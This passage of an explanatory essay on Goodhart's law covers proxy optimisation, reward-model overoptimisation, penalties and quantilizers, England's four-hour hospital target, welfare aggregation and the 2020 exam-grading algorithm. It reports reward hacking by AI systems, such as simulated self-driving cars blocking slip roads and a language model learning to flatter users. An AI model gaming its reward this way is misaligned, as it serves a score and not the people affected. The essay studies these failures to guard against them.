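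Suppose the office now lets the assistant trade speed against warmth, giving them equal weight, while civility and honesty stay fixed. The squares of speed and warmth add up to 50, so speed plus warmth is largest when both are 5. The office then does the same with civility and honesty. All four attributes are now 5, giving a value of 20, the highest possible. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove more generally that repeatedly trading the most sensitive attribute against the least sensitive one leads to the best state, as long as the AI leaves the other attributes alone and both value and the resource constraint have the usual diminishing-returns shape.

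The guarantee is weaker if the office can't hold the other attributes fixed. The office should then put the most sensitive attributes into the proxy. The value will rise for a while, provided that the system doesn't waste resources and the office revises the proxy before conditions change too much. An office that reviews its targets every April can safely use a slow system, but perhaps not one that changes the whole repair service in a week. If a system might destroy a lot of warmth to gain a little speed, the only safe choice in the model is to switch it off immediately.

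### When the result applies

Neth (2026) argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that compactness is the wrong condition because it is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because it guarantees harm only if some attribute missing from the proxy can fall very low, which is often impossible. In the housing example, no attribute can fall below zero, so the value never falls below 14.1. If the office had started with all four attributes at 3, for a value of 12, pushing the proxy to its limit would have left tenants better off than before. A badly run office can therefore improve by pursuing a crude target to the end, and may conclude that the target was good.

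Compactness is too strong because it excludes any situation where there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth points out that a proxy can do harm in those situations too.

He proposes two conditions instead. Minimal Balance holds if the best feasible state always has at least one unmeasured attribute above its minimum. Maximising the proxy then can't lead to the best state, because it drives every unmeasured attribute to its minimum. Actual Balance holds if some unmeasured attribute is above its minimum now, and every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present one. Maximising the proxy will then eventually leave things worse than at the start.

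The housing example meets Minimal Balance, because its best state has all four attributes at 5. It doesn't meet Actual Balance. If warmth fell to zero and the office divided its resources equally among the other three attributes, each would reach about 5.77, for a total of 17.3, which is better than the initial 16. The total still ended at 14.1, because the assistant let honesty fall to zero as well. Harm can therefore happen without Actual Balance, although Actual Balance guarantees eventual harm.

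Neth's way of measuring the loss helps an office decide whether to pay for better information. The best possible value is 20 and the proxy leads to 14.1, so the ideal proxy loss is 5.9. The office should pay for inspecting flats and interviewing tenants if doing so would let it pursue the true goal and would cost the equivalent of less than 5.9 points. Compared with leaving things as they were, the actual loss is 1.9.

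He also doubts that updating the proxy would help many institutions. The full procedure requires the office to measure every attribute and how much each one matters, and an office that could do that would have little need for a proxy. A less demanding approach is to pursue the best available proxy and stop when things seem to be getting worse overall. The office then needs to know only the direction of change, but even this can be hard to judge. Damp may take two winters to appear, and a rise in the number of cold flats may be due to the weather. The theorems also concern only the long run, so an office can't use them to predict whether its proxy will turn harmful next month or in ten years.

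Neth notes that leaving attributes out is only one way for a proxy to be imperfect. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies proxies that look much better than those that leave attributes out. In one example, a railway junction has four possible settings, which people rate 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0. The setting rated 0 makes two trains collide. An AI system agrees with people about the first three settings but rates the collision 1. If it controls the junction, it will choose the collision because it rates that setting highest.

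They prove that this can happen with any number of states. As long as people consider no state perfect, a proxy that misjudges just one state can be catastrophic, meaning that fully optimising it leads to the worst possible outcome. Suppose the housing office has 1,000 stock replies and scores 999 of them correctly. The other reply tells a tenant with a gas leak that her case is closed, and it gets the highest score. A test of 100 replies chosen at random has a 90% chance of missing it. An assistant that chose replies at random would send it about once in a thousand times, while one that always chose the highest-scoring reply would send it to everybody.

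A proxy that includes every attribute can still fail if it weighs them wrongly. In the housing example, suppose the assistant's target counts all four attributes but gives speed and civility ten times the weight of warmth and honesty. The assistant will push speed and civility to about 7.04 and leave warmth and honesty at about 0.70. The value is then 15.5, below where it started.

These proofs show that catastrophic proxies exist, but not that they are common. Cross and colleagues construct one by adding a narrow spike to the true values at the worst state, and they admit that the result isn't a particularly natural function. They expect most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned. Estimating the actual risk would require an assumption about which proxies training tends to produce, and they make none. The proofs give the housing office a good reason not to treat 99.9%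 accuracy as proof of safety, but they don't establish how likely its own score is to contain a gas-leak reply.

### Why rare, very large errors matter most

Whether a hard search finds good replies or bad errors depends heavily on how large the errors can get. People's heights have what statisticians call a light tail, since nobody is ten times as tall as average. Wealth has a heavy tail, because a few people have thousands of times the average. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) uses the earlier equation, score = goal + error, to compare errors with different tails.

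A small calculation illustrates the difference. Suppose replies are worth anything from 0 to 10 points, with every value equally likely. The score is correct for 999 replies in 1,000. The software misreads the other one and adds a random bonus of 100 to 10,000 points. The assistant sends the highest-scoring draft. The middle column of the table assumes that misread replies are no better or worse than others, and the last column assumes that they are worth 0.

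| Drafts per message | Average value if misreadings are random | Average value if misread replies are worth 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| 50 | 9.6 | 9.3 |
| 500 | 8.0 | 6.1 |
| 5,000 | 5.0 | 0.1 |

The error rarely matters with 50 drafts, but a batch of 5,000 almost always contains a misread reply, which is chosen because of its bonus. If misreadings are random, the search then does no better than sending the first draft, and if they favour worthless replies, it does enormous harm.

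El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove general versions of this. If both the goal and the error follow bell curves, high scores become less informative only very slowly, and the goal keeps improving. If the goal has a ceiling and the error has an exponential distribution, whose tail is somewhat heavier, the goal improves and then levels off. If the error instead follows a power law, which has a very heavy tail, the goal improves and then falls back towards the level of a random choice. The measure remains excellent, however, if the goal's tail is heavier than the error's, as it would be if a few replies really were hundreds of times better than the rest.

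They also derive a rough guide for the heavy-tailed case. If score and goal have a correlation of 0.9, selecting less than about the top half may be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is about the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. Few institutions could claim that a score based on tone of voice tracks their goal nearly that closely.

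In a simulation, El-Mhamdi and Hoang compared 100,000 versions of a simple recommendation algorithm. The measure used to choose among them underestimated how quickly users become addicted to what they see, but it still had a correlation of 0.8 with the true goal. The version that scored highest on the measure, with 61,099, scored only 986 on the goal, while the best version scored 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not regard such a simplified example as compelling evidence about real platforms, but it does show that the option with the highest score can be a terrible one even when the measure correlates well with the goal across all the options.

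Most of their results assume that the error is unrelated to the goal, which is often unrealistic. For example, a score that counts polite words may overrate the replies that apologise instead of booking a plumber. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops this assumption. The conclusion still holds for bell curves. In what the paper calls the benign case, where the goal varies more than the error, pushing the score still raises the goal, even though the correlation between score and goal shrinks to zero among the highest scores.

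They construct a case with heavy-tailed error in which large errors tend to go with low values of the goal, much as in the last column of the table. Pushing the score then drives the goal towards its minimum. Unexpectedly, a lighter tail makes the outcome worse in this case. Accepting only scores above 10 cuts the goal's average to roughly 1/100 of its original value with one tail, and to roughly 1/1,000 with a lighter one. Very large errors are rarer with the lighter tail, so when one occurs, it is a stronger sign that the goal is very low. An office therefore needs to know which replies get the large errors as well as how large the errors are.

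*Take Goodhart Seriously* is more pessimistic. It argues from these results that harmful overoptimisation is plausibly the default for general-purpose AI under strong optimisation pressure, because the gap between proxy and intention is unlikely to meet the narrow conditions for a better outcome. It also argues that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. The first claim has less support than the second, because the theorems describe what follows from each shape of error but not how often each shape occurs. Majka and El-Mhamdi themselves call for research into how often heavy tails occur in real applications.

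An ordinary test is not much help in finding out, because it is least likely to contain the errors that matter. If the housing office checked 500 randomly chosen replies by hand, it would have a 61% chance of finding no misreadings. In that case, it would report that its score was perfect, and the assistant could go on to draft 5,000 replies to each message.

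## Deciding how hard to optimise

The housing office's assistant could compare ten drafts of each reply, or 5,000. The theorems on proxy failure describe where a search ends up if nobody stops it, but they don't give a number of drafts to stop at. Finding that number requires optimising a real score and measuring the goal along the way. When the goal is a human judgement, each measurement takes thousands of new opinions.

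In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI avoided the expense of human judges by using a large reward model instead. They called it the gold model and treated its score as the truth. It compared pairs of answers from a language model, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on 90,000 of these comparisons. The gold model had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion.

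The researchers then optimised a language model against one proxy at a time and recorded both scores. The gold score rose, peaked and fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

### A formula for the peak

To compare light pressure with heavy pressure, the researchers needed a measure of how far optimisation had moved the model from where it started. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probability p of each answer after optimisation with its probability p₀ before:

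KL = sum over all answers of p × log(p ÷ p₀)

The KL divergence uses the natural logarithm and is zero if nothing has changed. Suppose the housing assistant used to apologise in half of its replies and now apologises in 90% of them. Counting only that change, the KL divergence is 0.9 × log 1.8 + 0.1 × log 0.2, or about 0.37.

In best-of-n selection, the model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. The KL divergence then depends only on n:

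KL = log n − (n − 1) ÷ n

Gao, Schulman and Hilton wrote d for the square root of the KL divergence and found that the gain in the gold score, R, closely followed a simple curve:

R = d(a − bd)

Here a sets how fast the gain grows at first, and b sets how fast overoptimisation eats into it. With the invented values a = 1 and b = 0.25, the curve looks like this:

| Answers compared (n) | KL divergence | d | Gain in gold score |
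|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0 |

The gain peaks at d = 2, which means picking the best of about 150 answers, and falls back to zero at d = 4. The first ten answers bring most of the benefit. The researchers worked out the shape of the formula from tests with up to 1,000 answers, and it held when they tested it with 60,000.

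They also tried reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself. The results followed a different formula, R = d(a − b log d), and training used far more KL divergence for the same gain. An office therefore can't take a limit that worked for choosing among drafts and apply it to training.

Larger proxies had a smaller b, so they could be optimised harder before the gold score fell. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than guessing. When the researchers optimised a larger language model against the same proxy, the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. If that holds elsewhere, an office that buys a more capable assistant but keeps its old score should not expect that it can optimise the score harder.

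The experiment's main weakness is that the gold model isn't a person. Gao and colleagues point out that people's ratings can differ from what people want, and that their experiment leaves this gap out. ChatGPT learned to flatter its users because of this gap. An institution that relies on ratings faces both this gap and the one the experiment measures, so performance on its real goal may peak earlier than a curve like this suggests.

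### What later tests added

Overoptimisation also occurs in some newer training methods that skip the reward model and train the language model directly on people's preferences. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's verdicts as a stand-in for truth and found that the reinforcement learning formula fitted well. Discouraging long answers did not solve the problem and may have made it worse.

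The 2022 experiment had left open how the safe amount of pressure depends on the amount of data behind the proxy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, took this up with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. They first proved a ceiling on the gain in a simplified model, where the quality of each answer is an independent draw from a bell curve. Roughly:

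gain ≤ σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and log(pM))

K is the KL divergence the office allows, M is the number of comparisons, p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given question, and σ is the spread in quality. Once K exceeds log(pM), the data contain no more information about which answers are best, so optimising harder can't raise the ceiling on quality and risks overoptimisation. The paper therefore recommends letting K grow in step with log(pM).

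The gain grows slowly because of the logarithm. If the gain is proportional to the square root of log M, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises it by only 41%.

In their experiments the peak gain did grow about that slowly. With the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak and plain log M explained 99.0%, so that result hardly favours either. The larger proxies favoured the square root more clearly. A straight line in M fitted badly throughout. Aouad and colleagues only selected or reweighted answers that a fixed model had already written, and they name human preferences and actual training as the next things to test.

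### Stopping early

The simplest limit is to stop before the peak. The invented curve shows why it is better to stop too early than too late. Six answers give about the same gain as 22,000, with a tiny fraction of the computation and far less chance of finding one of the score's rare, very large errors.

To find the peak, though, the office needs a measure of the goal that it trusts more than the score. It could run the assistant with one, ten, 50 and 150 drafts on different groups of tenants and inspect their flats a month later. That takes time and inspectors. The result holds only for that score and method, so the office has to repeat the trial when either changes.

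Stopping early also gives up any real improvement beyond the stopping point, which matters most when the proxy is good.

Another option is to update the proxy with new human judgements during training. Under some simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same distance d into k rounds, with a new reward model each time, adds b × d × log k to the final gold score. This doesn't reduce the part of a high score that is due to luck, and people have to supply new judgements in every round.

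### Penalising departures from normal behaviour

An institution can also let the search continue but subtract points for straying from normal behaviour. Developers of language models commonly do this by subtracting a multiple of the KL divergence. In the 2022 experiment, this penalty did no better than stopping early at the same KL divergence, though Gao, Schulman and Hilton warned that the result might depend on their settings.

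In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) argue that developers have been penalising the wrong thing. They start from a base policy, a normal way of behaving such as how people drive. They call a proxy reasonable if it correlates with the true goal under that policy. They define reward hacking as optimising the proxy in a way that serves the true goal less well than the base policy did.

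They tested this in simulators. In the traffic simulator, a few self-driving cars share a motorway with human drivers. The goal is short journeys for everyone, and the proxy is average speed, which correlates with short journeys when people drive normally. When trained to maximise average speed, the self-driving cars learned to block the slip roads. This sped up traffic on the motorway and raised the average speed, but the cars on the slip roads waited indefinitely.

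In the pandemic simulator, the system sets lockdown rules, and the proxy leaves out their political downsides. In the glucose simulator, the system gives insulin to patients with type 1 diabetes. The goal is the patients' health, but the proxy prioritises saving money on insulin.

The next table gives the loss on the true goal, so lower is better. The columns use different scales, so the figures can only be compared within a column.

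| | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 2.28 | 12.26 | 72.6 |
| Proxy optimised with no penalty | 57.38 | 29.57 | 599.0 |
| KL penalty on each action | 1.33 | 12.20 | 73.4 |
| Best penalty on the situations reached | 1.15 | 10.24 | 47.6 |
| Trained on the true goal | 0.93 | 2.65 | 43.4 |

Without a penalty, the results were disastrous. The usual penalty, which applies to each action, prevented the disaster but brought almost no improvement for the pandemic or glucose. Giving slightly less insulin at each dose looks normal, but over time it takes a patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Penalising unusual situations, such as dangerous glucose levels, worked better. At the housing office, one more request for a photograph hardly changes any single reply, but it might greatly change how many tenants give up. The office should therefore check how cases end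 against how they used to end, as well as checking the wording of replies.

Laidlaw and colleagues also recommend a different measure of distance, the chi-squared divergence, because it punishes very unusual behaviour much harder. If a situation becomes 1,000 times as likely as it was, the KL penalty on it grows with the logarithm of 1,000, about 7, while the chi-squared penalty grows with 1,000 itself. Their theory sets the strength of the penalty, λ, from the correlation r between proxy and goal under the base policy, and from the spread σ of the proxy:

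λ = σ√(1 − r²)

With a correlation of 0.6 the penalty is 0.8σ, and with 0.95 it is about 0.31σ, so a better proxy needs less restraint.

The figures in the table somewhat overstate how well the method would work in practice. For each kind of penalty, they come from the strength that gave the best true result, which an institution usually can't see. The larger problem is that a penalty for unusual behaviour preserves normal behaviour, whether it is good or bad. In traffic and glucose control, the best penalty achieved about 85% of the improvement that training on the true goal achieved. In the pandemic simulator it achieved about 21%, apparently because good policy there looked very different from the base policy. If the housing office's staff have always neglected tenants who need an interpreter, the penalty will make the assistant more likely to keep neglecting them.

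### Choosing at random among the better options

A quantilizer, proposed by Jessica Taylor of the research institute MIRI, ranks options by score and picks one at random from the top few per cent. The options come from a base distribution, such as the replies a human employee might send, weighted by how likely each one is.

MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives Taylor's guarantee that if the system picks from the top 10% of options, its expected cost is at most ten times that of following the base distribution. Picking from the top 1% raises the limit to 100 times. This is because concentrating all the probability on a tenth of the options makes each of them at most ten times as likely as before.

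A random choice would send the earlier gas-leak reply once in 1,000 times, and a search for the top score would send it every time. A quantilizer that picks from the top 10% would send it once in 100 times.

Picking at random from the top-scoring drafts makes the typical reply worse. In the earlier bell-curve example, a random draft from the top 50 of 500 would be worth only about 12 points more than average, compared with 21 to 22 for the best-scoring one. A failure once in 100 times is also still far too often when the problem is a gas leak.

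The guarantee also weakens over several choices. If a harmful plan takes three steps, and staff would take each step 1 time in 100, they would carry out the whole plan once in a million times. A quantilizer that picks each step separately from the top 10% could carry it out once in 1,000 times. Taylor showed that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. The approach also depends on a sensible base distribution, just as Laidlaw's penalty depends on the base policy.

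### Several measures with minimum levels

Institutions will be more familiar with optimising one measure while holding others above a minimum. The housing office could ask the assistant to cut costs, provided 95% of repairs pass inspection and no flat goes without heating for more than three days.

Somebody has to choose those levels. In the earlier model, the assistant raised speed and civility at the expense of warmth and honesty, and the best possible total was 20. If the office sets a minimum for warmth and honesty, the assistant will provide exactly that much, because it gets no reward for exceeding the minimum. A minimum of 2 for each gives a total of 17.6, and a minimum of 5 gives the full 20. A minimum of 7 uses so many resources that the total falls to 16, which is no better than the total the office started with.

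Laidlaw and colleagues object that constraints just move the difficulty from designing a good score to choosing the right constraints and weights. They are right, but the new task may be easier. Tenants who can't agree how many minutes of waiting are worth a degree of warmth may still agree that three days without heating is too long. But minimum standards don't protect anything that nobody thought to list, and the listed measures have to be hard to fake, since the system or its managers now have a reason to fake them too.

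### The four-hour target in English hospitals

England tested a minimum level with heavy penalties on a large scale. From December 2004, hospitals had to admit, discharge or transfer 98% of emergency patients within four hours of arrival. The government lowered the figure to 95% in November 2010. In 2011–12, a hospital that missed the target in a given week paid a fine of about $300 for each patient who waited more than four hours, which was more than twice the average payment for treating a patient. Managers who kept missing the target were likely to lose their jobs.

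*Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2019) concluded that England's four-hour target for emergency departments saved lives, even though such a target seems likely to cause overoptimisation. The paper quotes a medical student who said that a patient's name on the screen "lights up like a Christmas tree" after three hours.

The whole country had adopted the target at once, so the researchers had no untreated group for comparison. They instead used the bunching it caused: in records of 24.7 million visits between April 2011 and March 2013, a large number of patients left the department just before the four-hour mark. The researchers set aside everyone who left between 180 and 400 minutes, fitted a smooth curve to the rest, and used it to estimate how many patients would have left at each point in that window without the target. The surplus just before four hours matched the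 shortage after it, which gave them the number of patients who left earlier because of the target.

To measure the effect on deaths, they had to allow for the fact that patients who wait longer tend to be sicker. Suppose that 70% of the patients who left between three and four hours would have done so anyway, with an expected death rate of 2.5%, and that the target moved the other 30% forward from later, with an expected rate of 3.5%. The mixed group should then have a death rate of 2.8%:

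0.7 × 2.5% + 0.3 × 3.5% = 2.8%

If the actual rate is 2.4%, the target has cut the death rate by 0.4 percentage points, or 14%. These inputs are invented, but the researchers found the same reductions in deaths within 30 days. Waits fell by an average of 21 minutes for patients in the affected range, and by 59 minutes for those the target moved forward. The published version (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2023) keeps the 21-minute and 14% figures.

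The Institute for Fiscal Studies' *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives* reports a smaller reduction after a year, with mortality falling from 9% to 8.7%, so some of the patients saved in the first month probably died later in the year. The institute still estimates about 15,000 fewer deaths in 2012–13.

The method assumes that the patients moved forward were like those who still waited too long. The two groups were similar in age and in how many had come by ambulance. The patients moved forward had slightly worse past health, which would make the estimate of lives saved too low. The study compares keeping the target with removing its incentive but keeping the extra staff and computer systems that hospitals had brought in to meet it. It can't show what happened when the target began, or what happened to patients before the clock started.

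### The dispute over gaming

*What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) calls the regime behind such targets "targets and terror" and compares it with Soviet planning. Soviet managers learned not to beat a target by much, because the planners would raise it the next year. They neglected quality, which the plan did not measure. Managers who were exceeding the target also had a reason to let their performance slip towards it.

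Their most telling example comes from family doctors, who had to see patients within 48 hours. During the 2005 election campaign, a voter told Tony Blair that many practices had responded by refusing to book appointments more than 48 hours ahead, so a patient who wanted to see the doctor the following week had to ring again. This is an anecdote, but it shows how a practice could meet the target while making the service worse.

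Bevan and Hood argue that when a hospital reports that it has met its targets, the government can't tell whether all is well or whether the hospital has neglected what nobody measures, met the letter of the target while defeating its purpose, or altered the data.

The emergency departments did some of this. The target raised the share of patients admitted to a ward by 4.6 percentage points, yet Gruber and colleagues found no significant increase in the treatment those patients received. Doctors seem to have made many of the extra admissions to meet the target, and the extra admissions raised the government's payments for inpatient care by about 5%. Altered records were a much smaller problem. When staff invent times, they tend to use some last digits more than others, and on that test fewer than 1% of records looked wrong.

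The two studies mostly agree about the facts. The journalist Nicholas Timmins, whom LSE quotes, also thinks the approach worked, because waiting times in England fell "sharply and steadily". Bevan and Hood are right that a met target is weak evidence of good care. Gruber and colleagues instead used official records of deaths, for which the hospitals had no target.

### Why pressure helped emergency patients

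The most important difference between the four-hour target and the 48-hour one is that waiting in an emergency department appears to be dangerous in itself. Shortening the wait therefore helped patients directly, whereas a friendlier message does not warm a flat. Gruber and colleagues compared patients by diagnosis and found that the sickest groups had the largest cuts in waiting and the largest falls in deaths, but no larger rise in admissions. When the wards were crowded, the target produced fewer extra admissions, but the fall in deaths was about the same. The researchers concede in VoxEU that these comparisons do not prove cause and effect. However, *Long delays to admission in emergency departments cause higher mortality* (Black, 2022) describes a Canadian study and a later English one that also link long waits to deaths.

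It also mattered that the easiest ways to meet the target did limited damage. A hospital could stop the clock by admitting a patient unnecessarily, which wasted money but left the patient in a hospital bed. A family practice could stop it by closing its appointment book.

The doctors also cared about work that the target did not reward. A patient with a knife wound gets immediate treatment with or without a target, and Gruber and colleagues give this as one reason to think that hospitals did not sacrifice other patients. This meets Holmström and Milgrom's condition that people do a reasonable amount of unmeasured work without a bonus. An AI system optimised only for waiting times would have no such reason to look after patients.

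Finally, the target required speed only up to a point. A hospital gained nothing under it by cutting a wait from three hours to one, and one patient in 20 could stay past the time limit. A target to make the average visit as short as possible would have rewarded sending people home too soon.

These conditions can change. The King's Fund's *What does the NHS England review of waiting times mean* notes that emergency departments now investigate and treat some patients at length and then send them home instead of admitting them overnight, as they once would have. For those patients, staying longer than four hours may be better care.

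By the same reasoning, the housing office can optimise hard to reduce the number of days a flat goes without heating. Each day matters in itself, and a cheap thermometer can show whether the repair worked. The office could require heat within three days in 95% of cases and fine contractors who miss that target, while checking that they don't meet it by supplying a fan heater instead of making the repair. Tone meets none of these conditions, so the office should stop tuning the assistant on it. If the office still wants to use a score to choose between replies, it needs no more than ten drafts to choose from.

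## Checking what happens to individuals behind the average

Even with an accurate score, from 0 to 100, for how well each of its 1,000 tenants lives, the housing office could miss serious harm to a few of them. Suppose it tries a new repair schedule that groups visits by street. For 950 tenants this means shorter waits, and their scores rise by 5 points. The other 50 live in scattered flats that fit into no group. They wait weeks longer for repairs, and their scores fall by 60 points. The average still goes up:

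(950 × 5 − 50 × 60) ÷ 1,000 = 1.75

Switching to the median would make things worse, because the median tenant gains 5 points. To find the 50, the office has to subtract each tenant's old score from the new one and sort the results by largest loss. It then has to decide whether those losses rule the schedule out.

### Three rules for the same schedule

If the office wants the highest total, it adopts the schedule, because 4,750 points of gain outweigh 3,000 points of loss.

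Under a rule that gives priority to the worst off, the answer depends on where people started. The strictest version of this rule, maximin, uses only the lowest score. A limit on any one person's loss uses only how much each person's score changes. The table assumes a limit of 10 points.

| Starting scores | Highest total | Maximin | Limit on loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone at 70 | Adopt (total rises by 1,750) | Reject (lowest score falls from 70 to 10) | Reject |
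| The 950 at 30, the 50 at 95 | Adopt (total rises by 1,750) | Adopt (lowest score rises from 30 to 35) | Reject |

In the second row, the 50 had been living far better than everyone else, and maximin allows them to lose that advantage. A limit on loss protects it, but the main drawback of such limits is that they favour whoever is already doing well.

Milder forms of priority to the worst off give a point more weight when it goes to someone with a low score. If everyone starts at 70, the schedule narrowly passes when the office adds up the square roots of the scores, but fails when it adds up their logarithms, which favour low scorers more strongly. The office therefore can't apply "We prioritise the worst off" as a rule until it specifies how much extra weight low scorers get.

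Chen and Hooker (2022), in *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization*, want designers to make this choice openly. Under their approach, a bank that uses AI to decide on mortgages would write down how much each applicant gains from a loan, then choose a formula for combining the gains. The formula could favour poorer applicants even when they are somewhat more likely to default. Telecommunications engineers already use something like maximin when they allocate bandwidth to improve the worst-performing service.

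A stricter limit on loss would allow no one to end up worse off. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (Song, Shahkar and colleagues, 2025) studies algorithms that narrow down a list of options from which a person then chooses. An algorithm achieves what the paper calls uplift if every type of user does better with it than alone. Achieving uplift and maximising total welfare can require different algorithms. In the paper's model, the algorithm with the highest total welfare never ranks options at random, but in some cases only an algorithm with some randomness achieves uplift.

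The office can also calculate how much protecting the 50 would reduce the total gain. Suppose a modified schedule leaves their visits unchanged and gives the other 950 tenants 1.5 points each. The total gain falls from 1,750 to 1,425, so protecting 50 people from a 60-point loss each lowers the average gain by about a third of a point per tenant. Tenants can discuss that figure much more easily than a choice between welfare functions.

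### Whether one person's gain can make up for another's loss

Utilitarians add up gains and losses on the principle that a point counts the same whoever gets it. On that principle, an office that gives up 4,750 points to prevent a loss of 3,000 is counting some tenants for more than others. The economist John Harsanyi imagined people choosing without knowing who they would be. A tenant equally likely to live in any of the 1,000 flats would have a 95% chance of gaining 5 points and a 5% chance of losing 60. Her expected gain is 1.75 points, so she should vote for the schedule, as long as the score already reflects how much worse a large loss is than a small one.

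Harsanyi also proved a theorem in 1955 that *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) uses to justify adding up individual utilities. The theorem assumes that society's preferences follow the standard rules for choosing under uncertainty, and that society is indifferent between two options whenever every member is. Under these assumptions, society must rank options by a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

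John Rawls replied in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that "utilitarianism does not take seriously the distinction between persons." Someone may sensibly put up with an hour at the dentist for years without toothache, because the same person bears the pain and gets the benefit. Rawls thought utilitarians apply this reasoning to a whole society as if it were one person. But a tenant who waits five extra weeks for heating gets nothing from the extra points in other people's flats.

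The philosopher T. M. Scanlon gives an extreme case. A technician is trapped under equipment at a television station, in severe pain, and rescuing him at once would interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match for 15 minutes. Most people think the station should rescue him however many viewers there are. If the station simply added up everyone's welfare, it would leave him there once the audience was large enough.

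Refusing to add up gains and losses across people can also harm individuals. John Taurek argued in 1977 that someone who can save either one stranger or five others has no duty to save the five and might toss a coin. Many philosophers find this very hard to accept, since it gives the five only an even chance when somebody could save them all. Maximin, which picks the option that is best for whoever ends up worst off, can be just as harsh. If one tenant is at 10 and the other 999 are at 90, it approves a change that raises the one to 11 and drops everyone else to 12. A landlord that rejected any change that caused someone a serious loss could not close an unsafe block if one resident would be much worse off elsewhere.

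Rawls meant maximin for a society's basic institutions. He wrote in 1974 that it was not for small-scale decisions such as how a doctor should treat patients, so an office that applies it to a repair schedule can't cite him as support.

Others have looked for a middle position. Alex Voorhoeve, for example, argues that smaller claims should count together against a larger one only if each is big enough to be relevant to it. A gain of 5 points may be too small to count against a loss of 60, no matter how many people receive it, in which case the 950 gains would be ignored. If those gains were 40 points each, they would count, and would together outweigh the loss. The theory doesn't settle where the line falls between 5 and 40, so someone still has to decide.

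The repair schedule is easier to judge than the theory. If everyone starts at 70, the large losses bring only very small gains, and the modified schedule makes most tenants somewhat better off and no one worse off. The office can reasonably limit individual losses and choose the schedule with the highest total within that limit, as long as it can relax the limit when keeping it would leave many people badly off.

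### England's exam grades in 2020

In March 2020 the government cancelled that summer's school exams because of the pandemic. Ofqual, England's exams regulator, asked teachers to give the grade each pupil would probably have achieved in each subject and to rank the pupils. The teachers' grades were generous overall. At A level, the exams that English universities mainly use for admission, they would have raised the share of A and A* grades from about 25% in 2019 to about 38%. Ofqual wanted the 2020 grades to be comparable with those from other years, so it used a statistical model to keep the national distribution close to usual.

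For each school and subject, the model estimated the share of pupils, P, who should get each grade:

P = C + r(q − p)

C is the share of the school's pupils who got that grade in recent years. The term q is the share of this year's pupils expected to get it, based on national data and their earlier exam results, and p is the same figure for the school's previous pupils. The last term, r, is the share of this year's pupils whose earlier results could be matched.

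Suppose 10% of a school's chemistry pupils have usually got an A and none get an A*. This year's group did a little better in earlier exams, so q is 16% and p is 12%. With r equal to 1, P is 14%. In a group of 50, the seven pupils the teachers ranked highest get an A and the eighth gets a B, however good she is. The calculation doesn't use the grade her teachers gave her.

Ofqual released the A-level results on 13 August. About 28% of grades were A or A*, so the model kept the national figure fairly close to the previous year's. It also lowered about 39% of the grades teachers had submitted, or roughly 280,000. Most of these fell by one grade, but about 3% of all entries fell by two or more.

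A lowered grade could still be right, since teachers had been generous. The clearest injustice was to pupils who differed from earlier pupils at their school. An outstanding pupil could be denied a top grade because no one at the school had recently earned one. If a school usually had one failure in a subject, the lowest-ranked pupil could fail without having sat the exam.

The model also gave students in small groups an advantage. Past results predict little about a class of four, so groups of five or fewer kept their teachers' grades, and larger groups of up to about 15 received a mixture of their teachers' grades and the model's. Independent schools tend to have more small classes, and their share of A and A* grades rose by 4.7 percentage points, compared with 2 points at state comprehensives.

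After four days of protest, the government and Ofqual withdrew the model's grades. Each pupil instead received the higher of their teacher's grade and the model's. This helped pupils whom the model had marked down, but it also brought back the generous grading that the model had been built to remove. Pupils with strict teachers now competed for university places with pupils whose teachers had graded more generously.

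Without exams, no set of grades could have been fair to everyone. But Ofqual had the teachers' grades, and could have listed the pupils for whom they differed most from the model's. If someone had looked at those pupils' work before results day, they would have found the worst cases in time to correct them.

### Five years of benefit from a donated liver

A schedule can be redrawn to spare the people it leaves worse off, but a liver given to one patient can't also go to another. Since 2018, NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs organ donation in the UK, has used a transplant benefit score to rank most adults waiting for a liver from a deceased donor. Statistical models estimate how long the patient would live with and without the transplant, up to a maximum of five years, and the score is the difference.

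That limit matters most to younger patients, as these invented figures show. All are in years.

| Patient | Expected life in the next five years without a transplant | With a transplant | Gain over five years | Gain over a lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 30 | 4.0 | 4.8 | 0.8 | 24 |
| Aged 62 | 2.0 | 4.4 | 2.4 | 11 |

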